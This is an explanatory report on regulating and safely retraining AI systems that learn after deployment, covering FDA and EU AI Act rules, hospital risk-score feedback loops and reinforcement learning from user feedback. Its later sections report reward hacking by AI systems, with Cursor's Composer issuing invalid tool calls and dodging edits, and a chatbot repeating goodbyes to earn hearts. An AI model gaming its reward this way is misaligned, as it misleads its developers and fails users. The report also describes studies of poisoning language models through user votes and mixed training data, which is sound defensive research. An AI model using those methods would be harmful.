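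Most devices with a plan are still locked models. In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, a digital health official at FDA, said that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, as Healthcare Dive reported. That probably still holds for nearly the whole market. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) stated in October 2026 that marketed devices are generally locked. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) describes one possible exception, but the headline is weak evidence that the tool learns while in use. The summary describes regulators letting medical AI evolve without restarting the approval process, which is true of any device with a plan. FDA is open to automatic updates in principle, and suggests that manufacturers who want them define limits on how far the software may change.

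Limits on change are harder to set in advance for generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in June 2026 that FDA had authorised a generative device. In August FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can change through their prompts, their guardrails, the documents they retrieve or the underlying model, and that open-ended inputs make it difficult to confine them to one use. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Oversight would then depend less on direction and more on intervention, because a regulator who can't define acceptable change beforehand has to be able to spot and stop harmful changes as they occur.

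### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, providers set the limits of change as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, rather than in a separate plan that a regulator authorises. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment under Article 43(4), which exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

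A hospital that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Yet it may be hard to tell when a modification is substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that uses a bought-in system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Each of these changes can affect who gets an interview, and whether it counts as substantial depends largely on whether it was foreseen in the first assessment.

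Article 15(4) adds a duty that applies only to systems that keep learning. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. The hospital score could easily create such a loop. If nurses check low-scoring patients less often, they will miss some who deteriorate, and the hospital will record those patients as stable. The next version will then learn to score similar patients as low-risk. It would stay within an envelope that only limits accuracy on recorded outcomes, because the records and the model both understate these patients' risk.

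The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. The term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, which manufacturers must follow as well. The Commission's guidelines on the subject were still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE. In October, Afdideh and colleagues still found the term ambiguous and knew of no EU counterpart to the US plan. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, which leaves some time to settle the question.

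Other EU product rules could serve as templates. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a similar definition of substantial modification. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, manufacturers should consider whether a software update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely. EU guidance on medical software includes a decision flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. CERRE wants the Commission's AI Office to publish similar lists of examples for AI. These would help more with a feature added on a known date than with a model that changes slightly at each of thirty retrainings, because no single retraining would resemble any of the examples.

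### When a permitted update disturbs another system

An update can stay within the limits set for its own system and still do harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthesia doses. The third warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating. It also uses the risk estimate, setting tighter alert thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients so that nurses get fewer needless alarms. The fourth allocates beds, partly on the basis of the third system's predictions.

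The first vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which improves accuracy for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the risk classes that the ward system receives no longer mean what they did when its maker tested it, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed the ward system itself.

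As a hypothetical example, if the surgical model used to put 30 of every 100 patients in the high-risk class and now puts 22 there, at least eight in every hundred move to looser thresholds on the ward. The new classification may well be more accurate, but nobody has checked whether the looser thresholds catch problems in these patients in time.

CERRE does not settle who should be responsible for this, and finds little in the Act about how companies along the chain should tell each other about changes. The American guidance comes closer to a practical test, since FDA asks manufacturers whether their software needs testing alongside other equipment that uses its output. Much of this work will fall to the hospital, which may be the only party that can see all four systems. It can keep a list of which systems use which outputs and run the chain on past patients before switching to a new version.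 It can also ask vendors to limit how much their outputs may shift, in addition to the usual limit on errors.

### A draft envelope for the hospital score

It is easy to write a numerical limit that misses a decline in performance. Afdideh and colleagues built software that checks each retrained model against preset limits, and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records. The rules required a clinical review if a version caught less than 66% of cases, or if it fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version. One retrained version caught 70.2%, which was above the minimum but 2.1 points below the first version, so the software sent it for review.

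The limits were looser on false alarms. A later version caught 82.4% of cases but wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% in the first. The software approved it because specificity only had to stay above 60%. These thresholds were illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own. But nurses who get twice as many false alarms may start ignoring the real ones, so an envelope needs a limit on false alarms as strict as the limit on missed patients.

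For the invented score, which catches 80 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, an envelope might look like this:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alerting nurses to adult ward patients at risk | Deciding who goes home or who gets an intensive-care bed |
| Training data | The hospital's own adult ward records from the past three years | Children, other hospitals, doctors' free-text notes |
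| Model | New weights for the same type of model with the same inputs | A new input or a new type of model |
| Alert threshold | A risk of 9% to 11% | Any other level |
| Patients caught | At least 78 of 100, and no more than one fewer than the incumbent | Fewer than that |
| False alerts | Up to 10% more than the original version gives | More than that |
| Patients flagged | A share within 2 percentage points of the original's | A larger shift, until staff have tested the connected systems |
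| Pace | One release a month, with a named approver | Automatic release or online learning |
| Duration | Twelve months | Any retraining after that without a fresh review |

The limit of 78 only means something if the test set is large enough. With $n$ deteriorating patients in it, chance typically moves the measured share by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

which is 4 percentage points for 100 patients and 0.8 for 2,500. A hospital with 100 cases would often reject a sound candidate or pass a poor one. It could pool several years of records, or test both versions on the same patients, which removes some of the noise.

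Two rules should accompany the table. First, the hospital may change a limit, but not to release a candidate that has just failed it, because a limit that can be moved once the result is known doesn't restrict what gets released. Second, the reviewer may refuse a candidate that meets every limit, because the people who wrote the envelope could only include harms they had thought of.

### The incentive to declare too much

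Providers have a reason to seek the widest envelope they can get, because a broad first assessment means fewer reassessments later. CERRE describes the choice of scope as strategic. The incentive is stronger under the AI Act than in American device law, because Article 43 lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to agree to the envelope before the product goes on sale. A provider could declare that it will "retrain on relevant data to maintain performance" and treat almost any later change as foreseen.

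The US figures suggest that abuse isn't inevitable, since manufacturers who could gain from a wide plan mostly haven't asked for any plan. But a US plan takes effort, because FDA expects more thorough testing for a broader set of changes. If FDA finds faults in the plan that the manufacturer doesn't fix, it can authorise the device without the plan. In Europe, a manufacturer can put a vague sentence in the technical documentation and face no consequences until an authority challenges it.

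CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a backstop, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. This is a notable concession, because the paper mostly argues for leaving routine updates alone, and its series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. CERRE adds that the benefit has to be weighed against the extra compliance work. The backstop would deal with gradual drift, but it might not correct an envelope that was too wide from the start, because a change that the provider foresaw is not substantial under Article 3(23), however large it is. To address that, the check would have to compare the current system with the original test results and ignore what the provider had declared.

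The American demand that planned changes be specific is the better safeguard because it works before release. The FDA recommends linking every planned change to its own test, for instance in a table. A provider can widen its envelope only by writing and justifying more tests, and a phrase like "relevant data" fails because nobody can say what would count as passing. An expiry date, as in the hospital's envelope, helps with problems the tests miss.

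Narrow limits also have a drawback. If every useful correction needs a new application, a supplier may leave an ageing model in place, and its errors may grow as they did in Williams and colleagues' bed forecasts. It makes sense to set fairly generous limits on changes to the weights and on fresh data of the same kind, because a good test can measure their effects. Changes to the purpose, users or types of input need much tighter limits, because a test designed for the old use provides little information about the new one.

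## Deciding what data the system may learn from

The hospital's envelope permits training on its own adult ward records from the past three years. Someone still has to decide whether each month's records fit that rule and are accurate enough to learn from. Discarding a record before training is much easier than removing what a model has already learned from it.

### Checks on each batch

Seven checks cover most of what can go wrong before training begins. Software can do the routine part of each check, but each also involves a question that a person must answer.

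| Check | What software can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted source | Reject records from any feed that is not on the list | Which feeds belong on the list |
| Legal basis and consent | Drop the records of people who have objected | Whether the law allows this use at all |
| Record of origin | Attach the source, date and processing code to each record | What to do with a record of unknown origin |
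| Quality | Reject duplicates and impossible readings | Whether an odd pattern is an error or a real change |
| Quarantine | Hold each batch back from training for a fixed time | Whether to release a suspicious batch |
| Limit per contributor | Cap the examples that one user, ward or device can supply | How high to set the cap, and whether contributors are acting together |
| Reserved test set | Set aside a fixed share of patients and block their records from training | Who may see the results, and when to refresh the set |

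To help staff check data quality, software can report that the average pulse on one ward rose by 15 beats per minute overnight. A faulty monitor or a flu outbreak could cause this, and if staff discard the flu patients' data, the system never learns from it.

Monthly retraining already provides most of the delay the hospital needs to quarantine new data. An online system has to add that delay, for example by learning from last week's cases instead of today's, so it adapts a little later.

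The hospital should assign each patient's data entirely to either the training set or the reserved test set, because one patient's readings on Tuesday closely resemble those on Monday. A model trained on Monday's readings will look better on Tuesday's than it really is. If software assigns patients by hospital number, a returning patient stays in the same set for years.

### Choosing which cases people label

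Doctors can't check every outcome. Suppose they have time to review 100 of the month's 2,000 records, and that in 200 of the 2,000 the score and the recorded outcome clash. A purely random sample would contain about ten of those. Reviewing only the clashes would find more errors but make errors look far too common. A reasonable compromise is to review 50 of the clashes and 50 of the other 1,800, both chosen at random, and then weight each error by the number of records it stands for:

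$$\text{estimated wrong labels} = \sum_{\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\text{chance of review}}$$

Each error found among the clashes counts as 4 wrong labels, and each error found among the rest counts as 36. If doctors find ten errors among the clashes and one among the rest, the estimate is 76 wrong labels, or 3.8% of the month's records. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 11%. The weighted estimate is still rough, since nearly half of it depends on one record.

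Comparing two models takes fewer labels. When the candidate and incumbent give the same answer, the label can't affect which of them made fewer mistakes, so doctors need to label only the disagreements. In the Fibresolve test, that would have meant ten patients out of 300. This reduces labeling less for models that may decline to answer when unsure. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports that, under its assumptions, determining with certainty which of two such models is better requires almost every label, so in practice a team has to settle for an estimate.

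Reviewers should also judge each case before they see the model's prediction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that a prediction can bias a clinician's later opinion. They suggest recording the clinician's opinion both before and after the prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting the ward.

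### Permission to learn from patients and users

A hospital may have permission to treat a patient but not to train a scoring model on the patient's record. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, ties personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected it and limits how long the organisation may keep it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI and personal data, applies these limits to every automatic change in retraining, and the organisation must also document each change. Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent, which the hospital must establish before the system learns from the first batch.

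Chatbot makers have mostly used an opt-out for consumers and an opt-in for businesses. Under terms in place in 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless the user switched this off, and excluded business customers' data unless the customer agreed. OpenAI's terms also let it train on a whole conversation if the user clicked thumbs up or down on a reply, even if that user had opted out. Anthropic introduced a similar consumer opt-out in autumn 2025. It kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise.

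Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, so a setting that is already on doesn't count. A company that relies on an opt-out generally has to claim a "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that this can be lawful for AI training. The company must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights and reasonable expectations. Ireland's authority let Meta train on European adults' public posts in 2025 after Meta had lengthened the notice period and simplified its objection form.

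Because companies revise their terms, the record of origin should include the terms and the user's consent setting on the day the data arrived. A company that stores only the current setting can't show in December that it had permission in March. Opt-outs can also skew the data. If lawyers opt out more often than students, the model will learn more from students.

### How a useful score spoils its own records

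Data can pass every check in the table and still mislead the next model. Suppose 100 of the hospital's patients would deteriorate without treatment. The score flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those. The record then shows only 60 patients deteriorating, 40 whom the score flagged and 20 whom it missed. The 40 patients helped by treatment look like false alarms. Because they are no longer counted as correct flags, the score appears to have caught 40 of 60, or 67%, instead of 80%, and the incumbent would fail the envelope's minimum of 78.

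If treatment saves a share $s$ of the flagged patients, a patient whose true risk is $r$ appears in the records with a lower one:

$$r_{\text{recorded}} = r\,(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.5$, a true risk of 16% is recorded as 8%. The hospital alerts nurses at 10%, so a model trained only on these records would stop alerting them to patients at this risk, even though the alerts had been helping those patients. Because the training window covers three years, this would not happen immediately. If the hospital switched the score on today, the alerts for these patients would continue for a little over two years, until affected records filled three-quarters of the window. Without alerts, more of these patients would deteriorate, and the recorded risk would begin to rise again.

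Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, identified the general problem that when a score already drives treatment, the new score that replaces it is miscalibrated. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this problem with intensive-care records. They divided data from a Boston hospital into ten periods, and after each period they retrained a model that predicts death. Each time, they changed the recorded outcome for some of the patients the model had correctly flagged, as if treatment had saved them.

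Even when only 5% of correct alerts saved a patient, AUROC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without any influence from the model. At a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.44. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the hospital example. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of correctly cleared patients, to represent neglect.

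One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues used New York records to simulate the use of a model that warns of kidney injury, which often precedes death. When half of its correct warnings worked, a new model trained on the altered records to predict death had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. The hospital's list of connected systems should therefore include systems that share training records as well as those that use each other's outputs.

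Evidence from a working ward system suggests a smaller effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on medical wards, since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulation closest to the real ward, where 10% of correct alerts averted the outcome, they estimated that each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%. These losses add up, however, if the model is retrained often, such as every month.

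### Correcting for patients the score has helped

Vaid and colleagues tried two methods, giving the model information about which patients staff had acted on and dropping those patients from the data. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that the first method can make the problem worse. An ordinary prediction model often learns that treated patients are at higher risk, so it raises their predicted risk even though treatment lowers their actual risk.

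Colacci and colleagues found that removing flagged patients who had no recorded outcome may help. But it also inflates the apparent risk. Suppose the hospital's score flags 200 patients, including the 80 in real danger. Removing everyone without an event leaves only the 40 who deteriorated, so the risk among flagged patients appears to be 100% when it is really 40%. The model may still rank patients well, but the hospital would have to recalibrate the model's probabilities before using the 10% threshold.

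Ansari and colleagues leave the records alone and correct the performance figures. Put in terms of counts, their formula for sensitivity recovers the right answer for the hospital:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed events}}{\text{recorded events} + \text{averted events}} = 1 - \frac{20}{60+40} = 0.80$$

In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, while uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. But no record contains the number of averted events, so the hospital has to estimate it from the effect of treatment. That estimate depends on the untestable assumption that the hospital has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas a ward score may change throughout the day.

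Withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients would give better evidence but could deny them help. Limiting this to patients just above the threshold would reduce the danger, though it would leave the highest scores unchecked. The hospital should at least log who saw each alert and what they did next, since most of the other repairs depend on that record. Vaid likewise urges hospitals to track the patients whom predictions affect, in the University of Michigan's summary of the published study, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

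### When a wrong prediction comes true

Adam and colleagues studied a different loop, which they call error amplification. For example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors believe the prediction and switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The false alarm enters the records as a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it. They exclude averted outcomes from their definition because those need different remedies.

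Their first paper on the subject, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), simulated the feedback loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. A model that started with a false positive rate of 20% raised more and more false alarms over 50 updates, while its AUROC stayed stable because the ranking of patients hardly changed. In yearly tests, updating the model worked better than leaving it alone when the labels were clean, but worse when the loop was present. False alarms increased fastest with small online updates that used only the latest data.

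The 2022 study used the same source of records, with 48 inputs, to predict death within 48 hours. Adam and colleagues trained models on records from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year and tested them on the next year's patients. They also used data on income and credit risk. In most runs, every false alarm became a positive label, which is a severe assumption. At a 10% death rate, a false positive rate of 20% would mislabel 18 survivors per 100 patients as deaths, in addition to the 10 real deaths. The results are better evidence of which designs are fragile than of how much harm to expect on a real ward.

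The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. The threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19%. One with a rate of 9% had a slightly lower initial F1 score but led to better models on average after 2002. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the false labels more closely, and standard methods of restraining them helped considerably. Frequent updates did no measurable extra harm when each version trained on all the data so far, but they did when training used a sliding window that dropped old data, as the hospital's three-year window does.

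On the credit data, none of the three methods Adam and colleagues tested identified the corrupted records better than chance. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was simply to drop every new case that the current model had predicted as positive. If the hospital dropped every flagged patient, it would lose 80 of its 100 most informative cases each time, so this remedy only makes sense alongside older data from before the score was in use. Giving less weight to suspicious records was the second most effective remedy, but it slowed learning when there was no contamination. Adjusting the predicted probabilities for the known false positive rate also helped and had little downside.

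A system that labels its own training data can become more biased even as its accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier retrained for 90 rounds as its data grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. The model supplied half of the labels in one experiment and 80% in another. Its accuracy improved by 2.4% and 1.6% respectively, but its tendency to label too many images as dogs kept growing.

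### Outcomes that nobody observes

In both loops the score changes what happens to people. With selective labels, an earlier decision leaves the outcome unknown for some of them. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version of the problem to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and notes that medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, in which only some patients receive the definitive test.

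Retraining only on cases whose outcomes are visible can go badly wrong even if the world stays the same. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. In a lending version of it, every applicant would repay, but the current model rejects the 90% who belong to one group. The lender sees repayments only from the other 10%. Retraining on them strengthens the rejecting rule as far as the model allows, whereas retraining on complete data would reduce the rule's weight to zero.

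Their remedy assigns each rejected applicant a range of plausible repayment rates and trains against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, this method closely matched retraining with every outcome known. A lender using it would need an independent reason to believe the range. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead has experts judge the likely outcome for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It treats those judgments as imperfect guesses and evaluates the model on them separately.

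If doctors confirmed deterioration with a blood test that they ordered mainly for high-scoring patients, the hospital would have few results for low scorers. It could fill this gap by testing a small random sample of them, at little risk to those patients. But no test can show whether a successfully treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment, so the hospital needs to know which problem it has before paying for more data.

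### Deliberate contamination through ordinary feedback

Users can also mislead a system on purpose. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of the worst posts merely repeated what users had told Tay to say. Quarantining training data would not have stopped those posts, and they make the episode weaker evidence about learning than people often assume.

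In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined the slower route, in which a model learns from users' votes on its replies. They simulated a user with no special access who rewards false or unsafe answers, then trained a model with 7 billion weights on those votes mixed with ordinary feedback. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were harmful, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51–65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the problem.

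The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False claims appeared only when many more of the feedback examples were harmful, reaching 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 were. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with the original 200 harmful examples. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and commercial services may have safeguards that the experiment lacked.

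They found that success depended mainly on the number of harmful examples, not their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a 73% success rate, compared with 34% when there were no harmful examples. A per-contributor limit of 1% of the feedback would therefore become weaker as the service grew. A fixed cap of, say, ten votes per account would keep one person well below 100, but it wouldn't stop many accounts acting together. Detecting coordinated accounts takes software that spots similar voting patterns and a person who can tell a campaign from a popular opinion.

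Adding clean data is an unreliable defence against harmful training data and can make its effects worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small language model on examples of cheating on a task, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. This data alone had little effect. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate peaked at 15.7% when clean examples of similar tasks made up 80% of the mixture. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate hardly changed.

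Their explanation is that the harmful examples alone don't show the model whether the behaviour goes with the task or with the instruction. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and in earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data sometimes weakened an attack or made no difference. Even so, a batch that looks harmless when checked alone may be harmful in the final mixture. The team should also train a trial model on the whole mixture and test it with the instructions and formats specific to each source.

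Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such peculiarities before mixing the data, for example templates or tags that identify where a text came from, but they have not tested this. An organisation that does this should keep the source labels in a separate file, where auditors can find them and the model can't learn from them.

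## Turning user feedback into a changed model

Feedback that has passed the checks on consent, quality and poisoning is still a log of events, such as a key pressed or a reply deleted. Before a system can learn from these events, someone has to assign each one a number. Those numbers determine which behaviour training makes more common, including behaviour nobody intended.

### From a keystroke to a change of weights

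The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which also gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

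$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the numbers set how likely a suggestion must be to succeed before the model shows it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training method, called a policy gradient, treats the model as a policy $\pi$. A policy gives each possible action $a$ (such as showing a certain suggestion) a probability in each state $s$ (the code as it stands). Once the user has responded, training changes the weights $\theta$:

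$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\eta$ is again the step size, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. A negative reward reverses the step, and a reward of zero leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion 60% of the time, and one weight controls that figure through a standard logistic curve. With a step size of 0.1, an acceptance raises the figure to about 60.7% and a rejection lowers it to about 59.8%. Three rejections cancel one acceptance, which matches the 25% rule.

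The formula works only for actions chosen by the version being trained, so after each step Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses before it can take the next step. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Holding every version back for human review would therefore slow the learning or force engineers to train on out-of-date responses.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are the company's own figures. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so almost all of the gain came from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

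The hospital could copy this design by training its score with a reward of 0.9 for each alert a nurse acts on and −0.1 for each one a nurse dismisses, which would reproduce its 10% threshold. But nurses with too many patients dismiss more alerts, so training could suppress alerts on the wards that most need help.

### Reward minus distance

Developers who train language models on feedback usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from a known version. The standard objective is to maximise

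$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is the model's reply.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$.
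- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, often the version from which training started.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the two models' reply probabilities differ. It equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when they are identical.
- $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of distance.

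The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply whose reward is 0.3 higher than that of every alternative becomes about 20 times as likely relative to them. A reply that the reference model gave once in 1,000 times would appear about once in 50, so the penalty discourages exploits but doesn't prevent them.

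The choice of reference model also matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with a penalty of this kind. The reference is a moving average of the initial and intermediate versions, so it changes along with the model being trained, and small permitted steps can add up, as in bio-creep.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

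In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar process for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which edits files and runs commands, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction into rewards. A training step then adjusts all the weights. Cursor runs automated tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues mention no distance penalty, so these tests are the main barrier they describe between a bad update and the users.

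Cursor also ran an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions and compares the results. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Outsiders can't examine the reward itself. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead, Federico Cassano, would not describe the reward signal for Composer 2. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, said live training needs more care than simulation. A simulator can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real request gets one attempt, and a strange result spoils a user's work. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation first.

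Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal through behaviour the designers did not want. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call could never receive a negative reward. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, a proper attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Composer came to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by keeping those calls as negative examples, though Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the problem was noticed.

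In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits fell. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. They could not simply penalise questions, because a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, so someone had to decide how often Composer should ask.

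In both hacks, the model exploited an outcome that carried no penalty. Tab also has such an outcome, but Cursor included it deliberately so that the model would make no suggestion when unsure. A reward designer can look for unintended ones before training starts by listing every way an interaction can end, including questions, timeouts and records the software will discard, and working out the reward for each.

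People wrote Composer's rewards but repaired them only after the model's behaviour had changed. At five hours a cycle, a fault that takes a week to notice can persist through more than 30 versions.

### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to finish a job and will object, so each hack becomes a bug report. They add that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Most of the argument depends on that condition, which neither of Composer's faulty rewards met.

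Some evidence supports Cursor. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose developers compared training on user behaviour with training on a reward model, a second model that predicts what users will like. In one live test, watch time rose by 0.610% with training on user behaviour and by 0.537% with the reward model. The paper says that training on user behaviour reduces reward hacking, but longer viewing is weak evidence for this, since a recommender that exploited its users could also keep them watching.

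Meta's character models provide a better example. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, revealing a fault that the training signal had hidden. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

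In another Meta experiment, users rewarded the hack. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when someone would give a chatbot's reply a heart, which happened to about one message in 1,000. The researchers then trained three chatbots, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety and a KL penalty. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

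Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two optimised versions of the chatbot. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. The researchers found the pattern by reading conversations, as it did not show in the number of hearts. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

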